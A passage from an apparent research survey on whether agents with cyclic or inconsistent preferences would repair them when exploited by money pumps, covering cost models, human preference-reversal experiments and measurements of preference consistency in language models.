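In the last column, more offers, a longer horizon or more copies would never make repair the cheapest response. Each copy would lose 2 either through gaps in the rule or through changed values, so the rule would still cost 5 less than repair with a thousand copies. If changed values cost each copy only 1, repair would be cheaper than the rule with more than five copies.

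Copies also make exploitation more likely, because a trader who learns how to exploit one copy can use the same offers on the others. A memory rule would need a record that all the copies share, so it would take more work to set up.

A short horizon instead favors tolerating the losses. If d is 0.9, tolerating them costs 1 and the blocking rule costs 1.2, so the agent should do nothing.

### Exploiters who adapt

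The example assumes that the rule always lets through a fifth of losses. A trader who notices which offers get through could make more of those and fewer of the others. If more than 70% of losses get through, the rule costs more than 8 and repair becomes cheaper. If every loss gets through, the rule costs 11, which is worse than doing nothing.

But traders can adapt to repair too, because they can still use fraud, as Bales points out. Suppose fraud replaces half of the losses the agent prevents. Repair then costs 13, the blocking rule costs 7, and toleration still costs 10. Repair is now the worst of the three because it prevents the most losses that exploiters can replace with fraud.

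These two kinds of adaptation have opposite effects on the case for repair, so an agent needs to know whether its exploiters are better at finding gaps in its rule or at finding other ways to take its money.

### Whether small inconsistencies cost little

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that an agent close to its best choice loses very little by narrowly missing it. Suppose a shop with no costs sells 100 − p items a day at a price of p. It earns the most, 2,500, at a price of 50. At 45 it earns 2,475, so a 10% error in the price costs it 1% of its profit. At 49.50 it earns 2,499.75, so a 1% error costs only 0.01%. An error one-tenth as large costs one-hundredth as much, because profit hardly changes with price near the best price.

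This doesn't apply to money pumps, because an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function and so can't be near the maximum of one. If it did apply, agents would rarely need to repair small inconsistencies. The most an agent with cyclic preferences will pay in a trade depends on the margin by which it prefers one option to the other. If every margin in the cycle shrinks to a tenth, the largest fees also shrink to a tenth, not to a hundredth.

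Repetition makes the difference larger. The shop that charges 45 loses 1% of its profit every day, so after ten years it has still lost 1% of its total profit. An agent that starts with 100 and pays 1 per round has lost 1% after one round and 10% after ten. A trader who profits from each round also has a reason to come back, whereas nobody benefits from making the shop's error worse. A small inconsistency may still cost the agent very little, but only if traders rarely exploit it.

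*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) describes a case in which a tiny error causes a large loss because firms design their offers around it. A borrower takes out a loan and repays it in two later periods. When the first repayment is due, she gives less weight to the second than she did when she signed the contract. She may also have signed expecting to be more patient than she turns out to be.

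Suppose the burden of repaying an amount x is x²/200, the interest rate is zero, and at the first repayment she will give the second only half its weight. These numbers are invented, but the contracts follow from the model:

| | Predicts her patience correctly | Slightly overestimates her patience |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | 200 | 300 |
| Repayments she expects | 100, then 100 | 173, then 0 |
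| Repayments she makes | 100, then 100 | 100, then 200 |
| Burden of those repayments | 100 | 250 |
| Benefit of the loan minus the burden | 100 | 50 |

The second borrower thinks she will repay 173 early, which has a burden of 150. The contract also lets her pay 100 early and 200 later. When she gives the later payment half weight, this option has a burden of 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, so she is just willing to delay. If she had expected to give the later payment 51% of its weight, she would have predicted a burden of 152 and concluded that she wouldn't delay. Expecting 90% instead of 51% would lead to the same contract and the same loss.

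Competition among lenders doesn't protect the borrower. The lenders make no profit on average, but they compete by offering her larger loans, which are part of her problem. The model assumes that she can deal with only one lender after signing. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that letting her refinance elsewhere wouldn't change the result if the first lender could charge a fee for it.

This is strong evidence against the general claim that small mistakes cause only small losses, but it isn't an argument for repairing preferences, because the borrower can be protected without changing hers. She could avoid the loss by predicting her own behaviour correctly or by signing a contract with a single fixed repayment schedule. In this model, underestimating her patience would cost her nothing, so she could also protect herself by lowering her estimate of it. Heidhues and Kőszegi recommend banning large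 penalties for small delays, which would help borrowers whose predictions are only slightly wrong.

Later work suggests that not every penalty is a loss that repair could prevent. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower whose patience varies at random but whose preferences are consistent over time. Even if she has correct beliefs about how her patience will vary, her credit contract gives her worse terms when she is impatient and wants to consume early. A regulator couldn't make her better off, because the contract is already the best one that lets firms break even when they can't observe her patience. An agent like this might find repeated penalties in its records even though its preferences need no repair.

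They also report conflicting results on long contracts. In an earlier model by Gottlieb and Zhang, the timing of consumption becomes approximately efficient as the number of periods grows, but in another by Citanna and Siconolfi, the inefficiency can persist. The formula for toleration assumes the agent expects to lose the same amount every period, so it could greatly overstate the losses from a flaw whose effects fade.

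### What else the effort could achieve

The 6 that the agent spends on search and checking should include whatever it gives up by not using that effort elsewhere, which Bales calls the opportunity cost of consistency. In his example, an AI system could use the same effort to get better at reasoning about financial markets, which would protect it from people who know more than it does.

Suppose the effort spent on repair would otherwise have prevented 12 in losses to better-informed traders. Repair then costs 12 + 2 = 14, which makes it worse than toleration, even though it looked better when we counted only the 2 for computing time. The blocking rule also has an opportunity cost, but a smaller one because it takes less effort.

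Bales notes that this objection might no longer apply if developers put enough effort into a system to make every worthwhile improvement, but he doubts they ever will. More capable agents may find it easier to search their own preferences, but they may also have more preferences to search. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that people notice more differences between options and have preferences about them, which gives them more ways to be inconsistent.

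This evidence is only suggestive, because animals and people differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that repair always gets easier as an agent becomes more intelligent. Keeping a simple record of past trades seems less likely to get harder in the same way, because the record depends on what the agent has been offered, not on how many distinctions it can make.

### Why company boards keep majority voting

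Many company boards keep majority voting despite competition, although majority voting can make a board's preferences cyclic. In Bales's example, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X.

Whoever sets the agenda can exploit this without charging a fee. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. An agenda setter who wants Z can hold the vote between X and Y first. X wins that vote and then loses to Z.

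Bales infers that the cycles aren't worth removing. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Countries keep holding elections even though they compete with other states for military and economic power.

One reply is that boards and democracies can't easily redesign themselves. A board may need shareholders to approve a new voting rule, and directors who would lose influence have a reason to oppose it. Its cyclic preferences could be causing serious losses that are still less of a burden than agreeing on a new rule. An AI system might be able to change its preferences by editing its own code, without negotiating with anyone.

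This reply weakens the comparison with AI systems, but it doesn't show that they would lose little by repairing their preferences. The 6 in the invented example covers finding the flaw and checking the change, so it would remain even if editing took no effort. Boards also lose more than time and legal fees when they give up majority voting. If Alice decided everything, the board's preferences would be transitive, but Bob and Carol would lose their say. The example counts this kind of loss as changed values, and easier editing wouldn't reduce it.

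Boards can also take the easier step of forbidding anyone from reopening a decision at the same meeting. This stops the directors from going round the cycle and doesn't require them to change how they vote. Someone can still manipulate the agenda, so this rule prevents only some of the losses, like the blocking rule in the example. We therefore can't tell from boards keeping majority voting whether they tolerate their cycles or block them.

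### When losses have no common unit

All of these calculations measure losses, effort and changed values on a single scale. An agent with cyclic preferences may not have one.

The agent can still recognise some losses. Dougherty describes the customer in his ice cream example as worse off financially and better off in no respect. She ends up with the same ice cream and less money, so she can recognise the loss without knowing how much ice cream the money is worth. But repair usually changes both which option the agent ends up with and how much money it has, so the agent needs a rate of exchange to compare the results.

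The first published money pump shows how an exchange rate between money and academic rank can be inconsistent. Mr. S., a professor, values one step in rank at more than $500 but two steps at less than $1,000, which implies an average of less than $500 per step. In Gustafsson's version, the dean charges him $20 for each of three trades. Mr. S. can tell that he has lost $60 but has no consistent way to convert that loss into rank.

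Whether repair costs less than tolerating losses can depend on how the agent values the repair's outcome. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an agent would pay 5 to have A instead of B, 4 to have B instead of C, and 2 to have C instead of A. If a repair will leave it with A instead of C, comparing the two directly gives a loss of 2. Going through B gives a gain of 9, because moving from C to B gains 4 and moving from B to A gains 5. If search and checking cost 6, the total cost of repair is 8 by the direct comparison and −3 by the route through B.

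The agent's preferences among the three responses can even form a cycle. Suppose it starts with A and 100 and goes through one round of the simple pump. If we leave out the cost of setting up each response, the results are:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Toleration | A and 99 |
| Never paying to take back what it gave up | B and 100 |
| Repair, by coming to prefer C to B | C and 100 |

The agent prefers A with 99 to B with 100, B with 100 to C with 100, and C with 100 to A with 99. It therefore prefers tolerating losses to using the blocking rule, using the blocking rule to repairing its preferences, and repairing its preferences to tolerating losses.

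Larger losses can make the agent prefer repair to toleration. After ten rounds, toleration leaves it with A and 90. It would pay only 5 to have A instead of B, so it now prefers B with 100 to A with 90, and it also prefers C with 100. The agent ranks the blocking rule first, repair second and toleration last, as in the original example.

Some cycles may cause no measurable loss. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* points out that an agent could prefer A to B but be unwilling to pay $1 for the difference, and that there might be no payment small enough for it to accept. A trader could instead ask for a small chance of receiving $1, but would need a physical way to produce that chance. Gustafsson's principle that every strict preference has some margin doesn't guarantee that anyone can exploit that margin. An agent with a cycle like this has nothing to gain by repairing it, even if it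 expects to live forever.

### What the agent needs for repair to be worthwhile

The agent needs to know:

- which preferences expose it to losses, and which of them it would give up;
- how large the losses are, measured in something it values consistently;
- how much a blocking rule would cost, and which losses it would fail to stop.

It also has to expect:

- more losses to get past the rule than repair would cost over and above the rule's set-up cost;
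- to go on facing those losses for long enough to recover what it spends on search and checking;
- exploiters not to replace the losses it prevents by using fraud or other methods;
- few ordinary choices in which its new preferences would lead it to something it now likes less.

Finally, the agent must be able to settle on one repair, make it without disturbing its other preferences, check the result, and apply the repair to any copies of itself that share the flaw.

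An agent that doesn't know how often exploiters will approach it can adopt the blocking rule and count their attempts. In the invented example, it would see about 2 attempts in 20 periods at the original rate, and about 7 at the rate where repair and the rule cost the same. Setting up the rule and waiting those 20 periods would cost about 1.4 at the original rate and 2.4 at the higher one, while a repair the agent might not need would cost 8.

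## Experiments on people who were exploited or shown their inconsistencies

Researchers have studied how people respond to losing money through their own inconsistency for much longer than they have studied this in AI systems. Most of the experiments on people use preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

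A typical experiment pairs a safe bet with a long shot. Several studies used this pair:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36, wins $4 | 1 in 36, loses $1 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36, wins $16 | 25 in 36, loses $1.50 |

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. The subject first chooses which one to play. Later, the experimenter shows the bets separately and asks for the lowest price the subject would accept for each. A random device then makes an offer. If the offer at least matches the price, the subject sells the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise plays it. Subjects do best to answer honestly, because overstating the price can only make them miss an offer they would rather have taken, and understating it can only make them sell for less than the bet is worth to them.

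In 1971, the psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein reported three such experiments in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. In the one that paid real winnings, subjects chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. Slovic and Lichtenstein suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little for the odds, which inflates the price of the long shot most.

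The economists Grether and Plott ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit this finding, but found the same pattern. When they paid participants based on the results, 26% of answers were reversals in the usual direction and 8% in the opposite direction.

An experimenter can make money from a reversal in three trades. An example from Braga (2003) appears in *Preference Reversal*, a survey of this research. A subject prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells the subject the long shot for $5, takes it back in exchange for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet for $3. The subject again has no bet and has lost $2.

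These reversals usually come from overpricing the long shot, though they look like preference cycles. Braga describes an experiment in which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked subjects to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They examined 620 reversals in which the sum lay between the subject's two prices. In only 10% of these did the subject's choices form a cycle, with the long shot chosen over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. In 65.5%, the subject took the money over either bet, despite having priced the long shot above that sum. These choices were consistent with each other but not with the price of the long shot. Most of these subjects could therefore stop the losses by lowering that price, without changing which bet they preferred.

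People can have real cycles too. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce them, based on a mathematical paradox that we can illustrate with three lotteries. Each has three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Chance of beating the next lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 in 9 |
| Second | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 in 9 |
| Third | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 in 9 (against the first) |

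Someone who always prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more can have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference over their lotteries, even after they allowed for random errors. Repairing such a cycle would mean changing a preference, so experiments on mispriced bets are only indirect evidence about whether people would do it.

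### Trading against people's reversals

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien tested whether people become more consistent after losing money this way. Subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks. After the first run, the experimenters made one round of trades with some subjects on every pair that showed a reversal. They had told these subjects that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers, but hadn't warned them about the money pump. The losses came out of a real $7 stake.

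| | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Average gap between the two prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades against reversals | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Trades against reversals | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by 34% among the subjects who lost money and by 11% among the others. Braga concludes that a money pump makes people less inconsistent. The evidence for this is less clear, because the first group started with more reversals and ended almost level with the second, and an unusually high count tends to fall on a second measurement anyway. The gap between prices also shrank by similar amounts in both groups, $1.50 and $1.38. The experiment tests whether a loss leads to a change, but a count of reversals doesn't show whether subjects changed their prices or their choices.

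In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) found a stronger effect with a simpler design. They showed 83 subjects three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and asked for a choice and a "fair" price for each bet. If the answers conflicted, they took the subject through the losing trades and asked about the same pair again, until the answers agreed. The 29 subjects who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds.

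| Pair | Reversals among subjects already exploited | Reversals among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First | | 29 of 83 |
| Second | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had lost money reversed again. The reversal rate among the rest also fell, from 35% on the first pair to 14% on the third, perhaps because everyone knew that they would have to make any trade their answers implied. Being exploited once made little immediate difference, since 17% of those who had been exploited reversed on the second pair, compared with 20% of the others. But the people who reversed on the first pair were probably more prone to reversals to begin with, so this comparison may understate the effect.

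Chu and Chu made it very easy for subjects to notice a loss and trace it to its cause, because the loss came immediately after the two conflicting answers and was followed by the same question. Braga also points out that nobody in this experiment could end up playing a bet, so their feelings about the bets didn't matter. A subject could avoid another loss by giving the higher price to whichever bet they had just chosen, whatever they thought either was worth. The experiment therefore shows that people quickly learn to give consistent answers, but not that their preferences changed.

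Subjects in both experiments also had to accept the trades, so they couldn't use the most obvious blocking rule, which is to keep both answers and refuse to buy the long shot. We can't tell from these results whether people would rather become consistent or just stop trading.

### Whether the correction spreads

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003, *Rationality spillovers*) tested whether people who had learned to be consistent in one setting would also be consistent in another where nobody could exploit them. This is relevant to the last premise of Omohundro's inference, that an agent also repairs inconsistencies that haven't caused it a loss. The setting without exploitation included hypothetical choices, and some of its lotteries offered experiences of nature, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear, instead of money.

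The correction spread to these choices, which is evidence that a correction can go beyond the choices that caused the loss. However, the new tasks still asked people to choose between a safe bet and a long shot and then price both, so the same lesson applied. Subjects stopped reversing by lowering their stated values, mainly for the long shot. This suggests that they changed their prices and kept their preferences between the bets, which is the smaller correction and fits the finding that the price was usually the answer that didn't fit.

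The loss may not be necessary. In *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007), learning about money pumps from hypothetical examples had effects similar to those of real losses. Both real and hypothetical money pumps also tended to lower the values people later stated for other low-probability lotteries, even when they weren't choosing between two bets. This could be a sensible correction if people generally overprice long shots. But a single price can't contradict itself, so these later tasks contained no inconsistency to correct, and someone who had been pricing such lotteries accurately would now sell them for too little.

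In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) doubt that we can learn much about everyday life from these experiments. They argue that outside the laboratory, people usually meet such obvious money pumps only in confidence tricks. They think people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by email, rather than by developing consistent preferences.

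### When market experience corrects too much

In most markets, nobody deliberately trades against a person's inconsistencies, but people can still lose money and see what others pay. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether put subjects in groups of five and asked each to name a selling price for a bet. The person with the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. After five auctions for each bet in a pair, subjects chose between the two.

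| Chosen bet | Conflicted with first prices | Conflicted with fifth prices |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 75% | 28% |
| Long shot | 8% | 33% |

Conflicts fell from 29 in 60 choices at first to 18 at the end, so many inconsistencies remained. The usual one-sided pattern disappeared because reversals of the usual kind became much rarer while the opposite kind became more common.

The auctions could have lowered the price of the long shot in at least two ways without helping anyone discover what it was worth to them. People might have copied the market price, which was low because it was the second-lowest of five. They might also have reduced their price after playing the bet and losing. The long shot in the pair above loses 25 times in 36, so most people who play it will have a bad experience even if they priced it correctly.

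Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, tested both explanations in two experiments with repeated auctions. They found little sign that people copied market prices, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes. Moderate experience eliminated the usual reversal. With more experience, people began making the opposite error, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher.

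This is a serious problem for the claim that losses lead agents to repair their inconsistencies. The subjects did respond to losses, and their answers became more consistent for a while. But a lost bet can be bad luck, and people who lower their price after every loss may keep lowering it after the original error is gone. The subjects were adjusting their stated prices, and nothing in this process would make them stop at the right level.

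Seeing the outcome of a bet can affect people's answers even when no money changes hands. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* finds that stable preferences plus random errors can't explain people's answers about purely hypothetical bets, but can explain their answers when the experimenters played the bets out without paying anyone. The results gave subjects a way to keep score, which may have encouraged them to treat their choices and prices as parts of the same task.

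Market experience seems to correct some anomalies but not others. People typically ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) ran a field experiment that gave people market experience and found that this alone could eliminate the gap. Loomes and colleagues also found that the gap shrank in repeated markets, but preference reversal did not decrease. Their design controlled for any tendency to copy market prices.

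Loomes and colleagues explain why a market would leave some errors uncorrected. Suppose a bidder values something at 10 but mistakenly bids 12, in an auction where the price depends on other people's bids. If the price is 11, she buys at a loss and has a reason to bid less next time. If it is 9, she buys for less than her true value, and if it is 13, she doesn't buy, so the mistake costs her nothing in either case.

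### Information without a loss

Researchers have also looked for the anticipatory route in people, by pointing out an inconsistency or giving an argument for an axiom.

In May 1968, Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a man who had just taken part in a preference reversal experiment. According to Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, he had chosen between two bets three times, picking the same one each time, and had also priced each bet three times. When she told him that his answers contradicted each other, he understood the conflict but at first defended both. He thought he might just like the sure thing, and said it wouldn't be right to lower his price for the other bet.

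The statistician Leonard Savage had the opposite reaction to a similar challenge from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and faces two choices, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice 1, option B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Choice 2, option C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choice 2, option D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

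Many people choose A and D. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, so the sure-thing principle requires people to ignore them. Once we cover the last column, the two choices are identical, and anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage broke this principle when he first faced the problem, then convinced himself that he had made an error. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since Savage revised a preference without losing any money. But he had built a theory on the principle, so he had an unusually strong reason to favor it over his first preference.

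In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave subjects choices of this type, then showed those who had violated the principle an argument for obeying it and the rest an argument for violating it. When the subjects chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

The original study was small and used imaginary money. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it with 147 subjects and real incentives in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and the violations again persisted after subjects were given the argument. Both studies test whether people who learn that they violated the axiom will judge that their choices need repair. Most violators apparently did not, since they kept their choices, which suggests that they didn't judge those choices by the axiom.

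Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by asking people about the axioms first. They paid subjects in a way that encouraged them to report truthfully which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When subjects' choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them change their choices or withdraw their support for the axiom. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit.

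This is the most direct test of whether people approve of repair by their own standards. Subjects changed their choices between lotteries, which goes further than lowering a price. But revising a few choices doesn't show that their preferences over other lotteries will satisfy the axiom. Some subjects may also have endorsed a rule because it sounded reasonable in the abstract, then felt obliged to stick to it.

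The two results don't necessarily conflict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that Nielsen and Rehbeck introduce the axioms abstractly and ask people whether they endorse them before showing them their inconsistencies, whereas Humphrey and Kruse confront people directly. People who have already accepted an axiom can judge their choices by it, but people who first see it as an argument against a choice they have just made can reject the argument. The 2026 paper counts only a handful of experiments on this question. Varaine and colleagues have since repeated Nielsen and Rehbeck's study with a focus on differences between axioms, which matter because someone can accept Transitivity without being committed to Independence.

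### Small stakes, short sessions and agents that can edit themselves

Subjects in these experiments often had little to gain from being consistent. Braga reports Glenn Harrison's estimate that an inconsistent answer in a standard preference reversal experiment cost about 0.6 cents on average, partly because each answer had only a one-in-18 chance of counting. Braga argues that the true cost could be several times higher, which would still be only a few cents. An agent facing larger losses would have a stronger reason to look for their cause.

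Larger stakes might also make people more careful before anyone exploits them. Braga describes a study by Peter Bohm, who asked people to choose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and to say what they would pay for each. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Among 32 finance students bidding with real money, only 15% did. If this holds more widely, low-stakes experiments exaggerate how inconsistent an agent will be when the outcome matters and underestimate its incentive to change.

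Experimental sessions are also short. Chu and Chu's subjects stayed consistent for two more pairs of bets, but we don't know whether they would have done so a month later, after thousands of unrelated decisions. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer's results would have looked like a success if the experiment had ended earlier, so behaviour that seems settled at the end of an experiment may still change.

An agent that can edit itself could make its correction permanent and apply it everywhere at once. A person who learns to pay less for one long shot still has to recognise the next one, while the agent could rewrite the procedure it uses to price every bet. This would magnify the effects of both good and bad repairs. If the agent lowered the price it would pay for every bet because of a run of bad luck, it would turn down good bets until it discovered the mistake.

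Changing an answer also has almost no downside for a subject, unlike the repair in the earlier comparison. Subjects don't have to search through their other preferences, and they can give a different answer next time if they regret the change. Their readiness to lower a price is therefore weak evidence that an agent would choose the more demanding repair.

People may not have stored preferences to edit. Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, so the method of asking affects the result. The economist Charles Plott argued instead that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice and feedback, which would mean that experience helps them act on preferences that were already consistent. If Slovic is right, a subject who stops reversing their preferences has learned a better way to answer. An agent of the same kind would have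 no faulty ranking to correct, so it would have to change the process that generates its answers.

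## Measurements of consistency in language models' choices

Omohundro's inference starts from a capable agent with inconsistent preferences, so it matters how inconsistent existing AI systems are. Most measurements come from language models, because researchers can ask a model to choose between two options thousands of times.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Much of this work responds to *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a list that included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that a model picks whichever has the higher utility after random noise is added. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that the choices were transitive, stable over repeated questions and well described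 by a utility function, and that larger, more capable models were more coherent.

Those models stated preferences but never received what they picked. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for the same trend in choices that had a consequence. They had 20 models choose between two Quora-style questions and answer the chosen one, or choose between two professional tasks and begin the chosen one. The 200 questions covered ten types, such as relationship advice and ethical judgements, and each model made 900 choices between them.

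One study measured consistency by taking sets of three questions and counting how often a model's three choices formed a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. More capable models tended to produce fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a published capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would mean the results fell exactly on a downward line.

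Replacing the index with each of six other measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. One of these measures was the model's release date, at −0.69, so it is hard to tell whether capability or something else about newer models reduces cycles.

A lower cycle rate can also come from stronger preferences rather than more consistent ones. In the earlier example, a model that scored A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 produced a cycle about 13% of the time because its answers were partly random. If the scores were 4, 2 and 0, the rate would be about 3%. Both models have the same perfectly consistent ranking, but the second model's answers are less random. Wang and colleagues found that preferences also get stronger as models become more capable (r = 0.51), which probably explains part of the trend.

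### The order and number of options

Many models favour an option because of its position in the list. A model that always picked the first option would choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the three questions happened to list A, B and C first, respectively. If the order were random, it would produce cycles as often as a model that chose at random.

Some of these biases are very large. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B two professional tasks, its odds of choosing the first were 257 to 1, other things being equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second task by about 40 to 1. Leaving out the models with strong biases weakened the correlation for questions from −0.67 to −0.60. For professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

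Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable if the question is whether a trader could exploit the model, since the trader could choose the order of the options. But the order bias may not be a fault in any ranking the model has. Its user could ask each question twice with the options swapped and average the answers, which would be a blocking rule rather than a repair.

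Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders in this way when they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. Eleven models ranked the portfolios transitively in 95.7% to 100% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. Every model passed every test of whether it preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.

Random answers had little effect on these results, because the researchers could read the scores of the seven open-weight models directly. But the task was easy. Each portfolio has only two features, and a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the return accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in those seven models' scores. High transitivity here is weak evidence that choices between jobs or moral outcomes, which differ in many more ways, would also be transitive.

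The same models did much worse on a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, adding an option that is worse than both A and B shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B. Suppose a model picks portfolio A 80% of the time and portfolio B 20%, odds of 4 to 1. When a worse portfolio C is also available, it picks A 57% of the time, B 38% and C 5%. The odds of A over B are now 1.5 to 1, so the model violates the condition even though it still prefers A.

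Despite the similar name, the Independence axiom concerns mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options, whereas this condition concerns adding to the menu without changing either option. The model in the example violates only the menu condition, so Gustafsson's money pump for Independence doesn't apply to it. A trader could gain from adding C only if doing so reversed the model's choice, and Buchanan and Foster find that the instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent.

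If adding C changes the odds by a factor k, the score on this test is 2 ÷ (1 + k). The model in the example scores about 0.55. Among the real models, average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, but these scores also depend on how decisive a model is. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Gemma responds strongly to returns, so this is roughly the effect of 1.8 percentage points of expected return. A score of 0.92 means a factor of only 1.17, but Llama responds so weakly to returns that this is the effect of about 4 percentage points. By this rough conversion, the irrelevant option affected Llama's choices more than Gemma's, even though Llama had the best score.

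### New versions of the same options

A utility function that fits a fixed list of options may fail to predict choices between new ones. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used. They had a language model write six variations of each statement, giving seven versions ordered from least to most desirable, much as descriptions of a flat might range from damp and dark to dry and sunny. The model being tested then chose between every version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A set of seven versions passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

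The models understood the order of the versions. When they compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of runs against the fixed statements passed. The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers:

| Model | Runs passed, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
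|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Size didn't reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model without a reasoning mode, passed 60.0% of its runs, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't appear to emerge from capability. However, their closest comparison covers three sizes in one family, and they note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

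A model can also fail this test without having cyclic preferences. If it chooses the flat over some alternative 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time after the flat is improved, the run fails. The model still prefers the flat both times, so a trader has no cycle to exploit. A cycle appears only if the improvement makes the model prefer the alternative.

A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, because a run in which the win rate never changes counts as consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average win rate changed little from the worst versions to the best. With reasoning on, only 58% of its runs showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Ignoring the improvements may be sensible, since even a much improved flat need not be better than saving a species. But it means that a high pass rate isn't always evidence of finely ordered preferences.

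The results varied widely by subject. With reasoning on, models passed an average of 89% of runs about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

### Random errors or several rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings.

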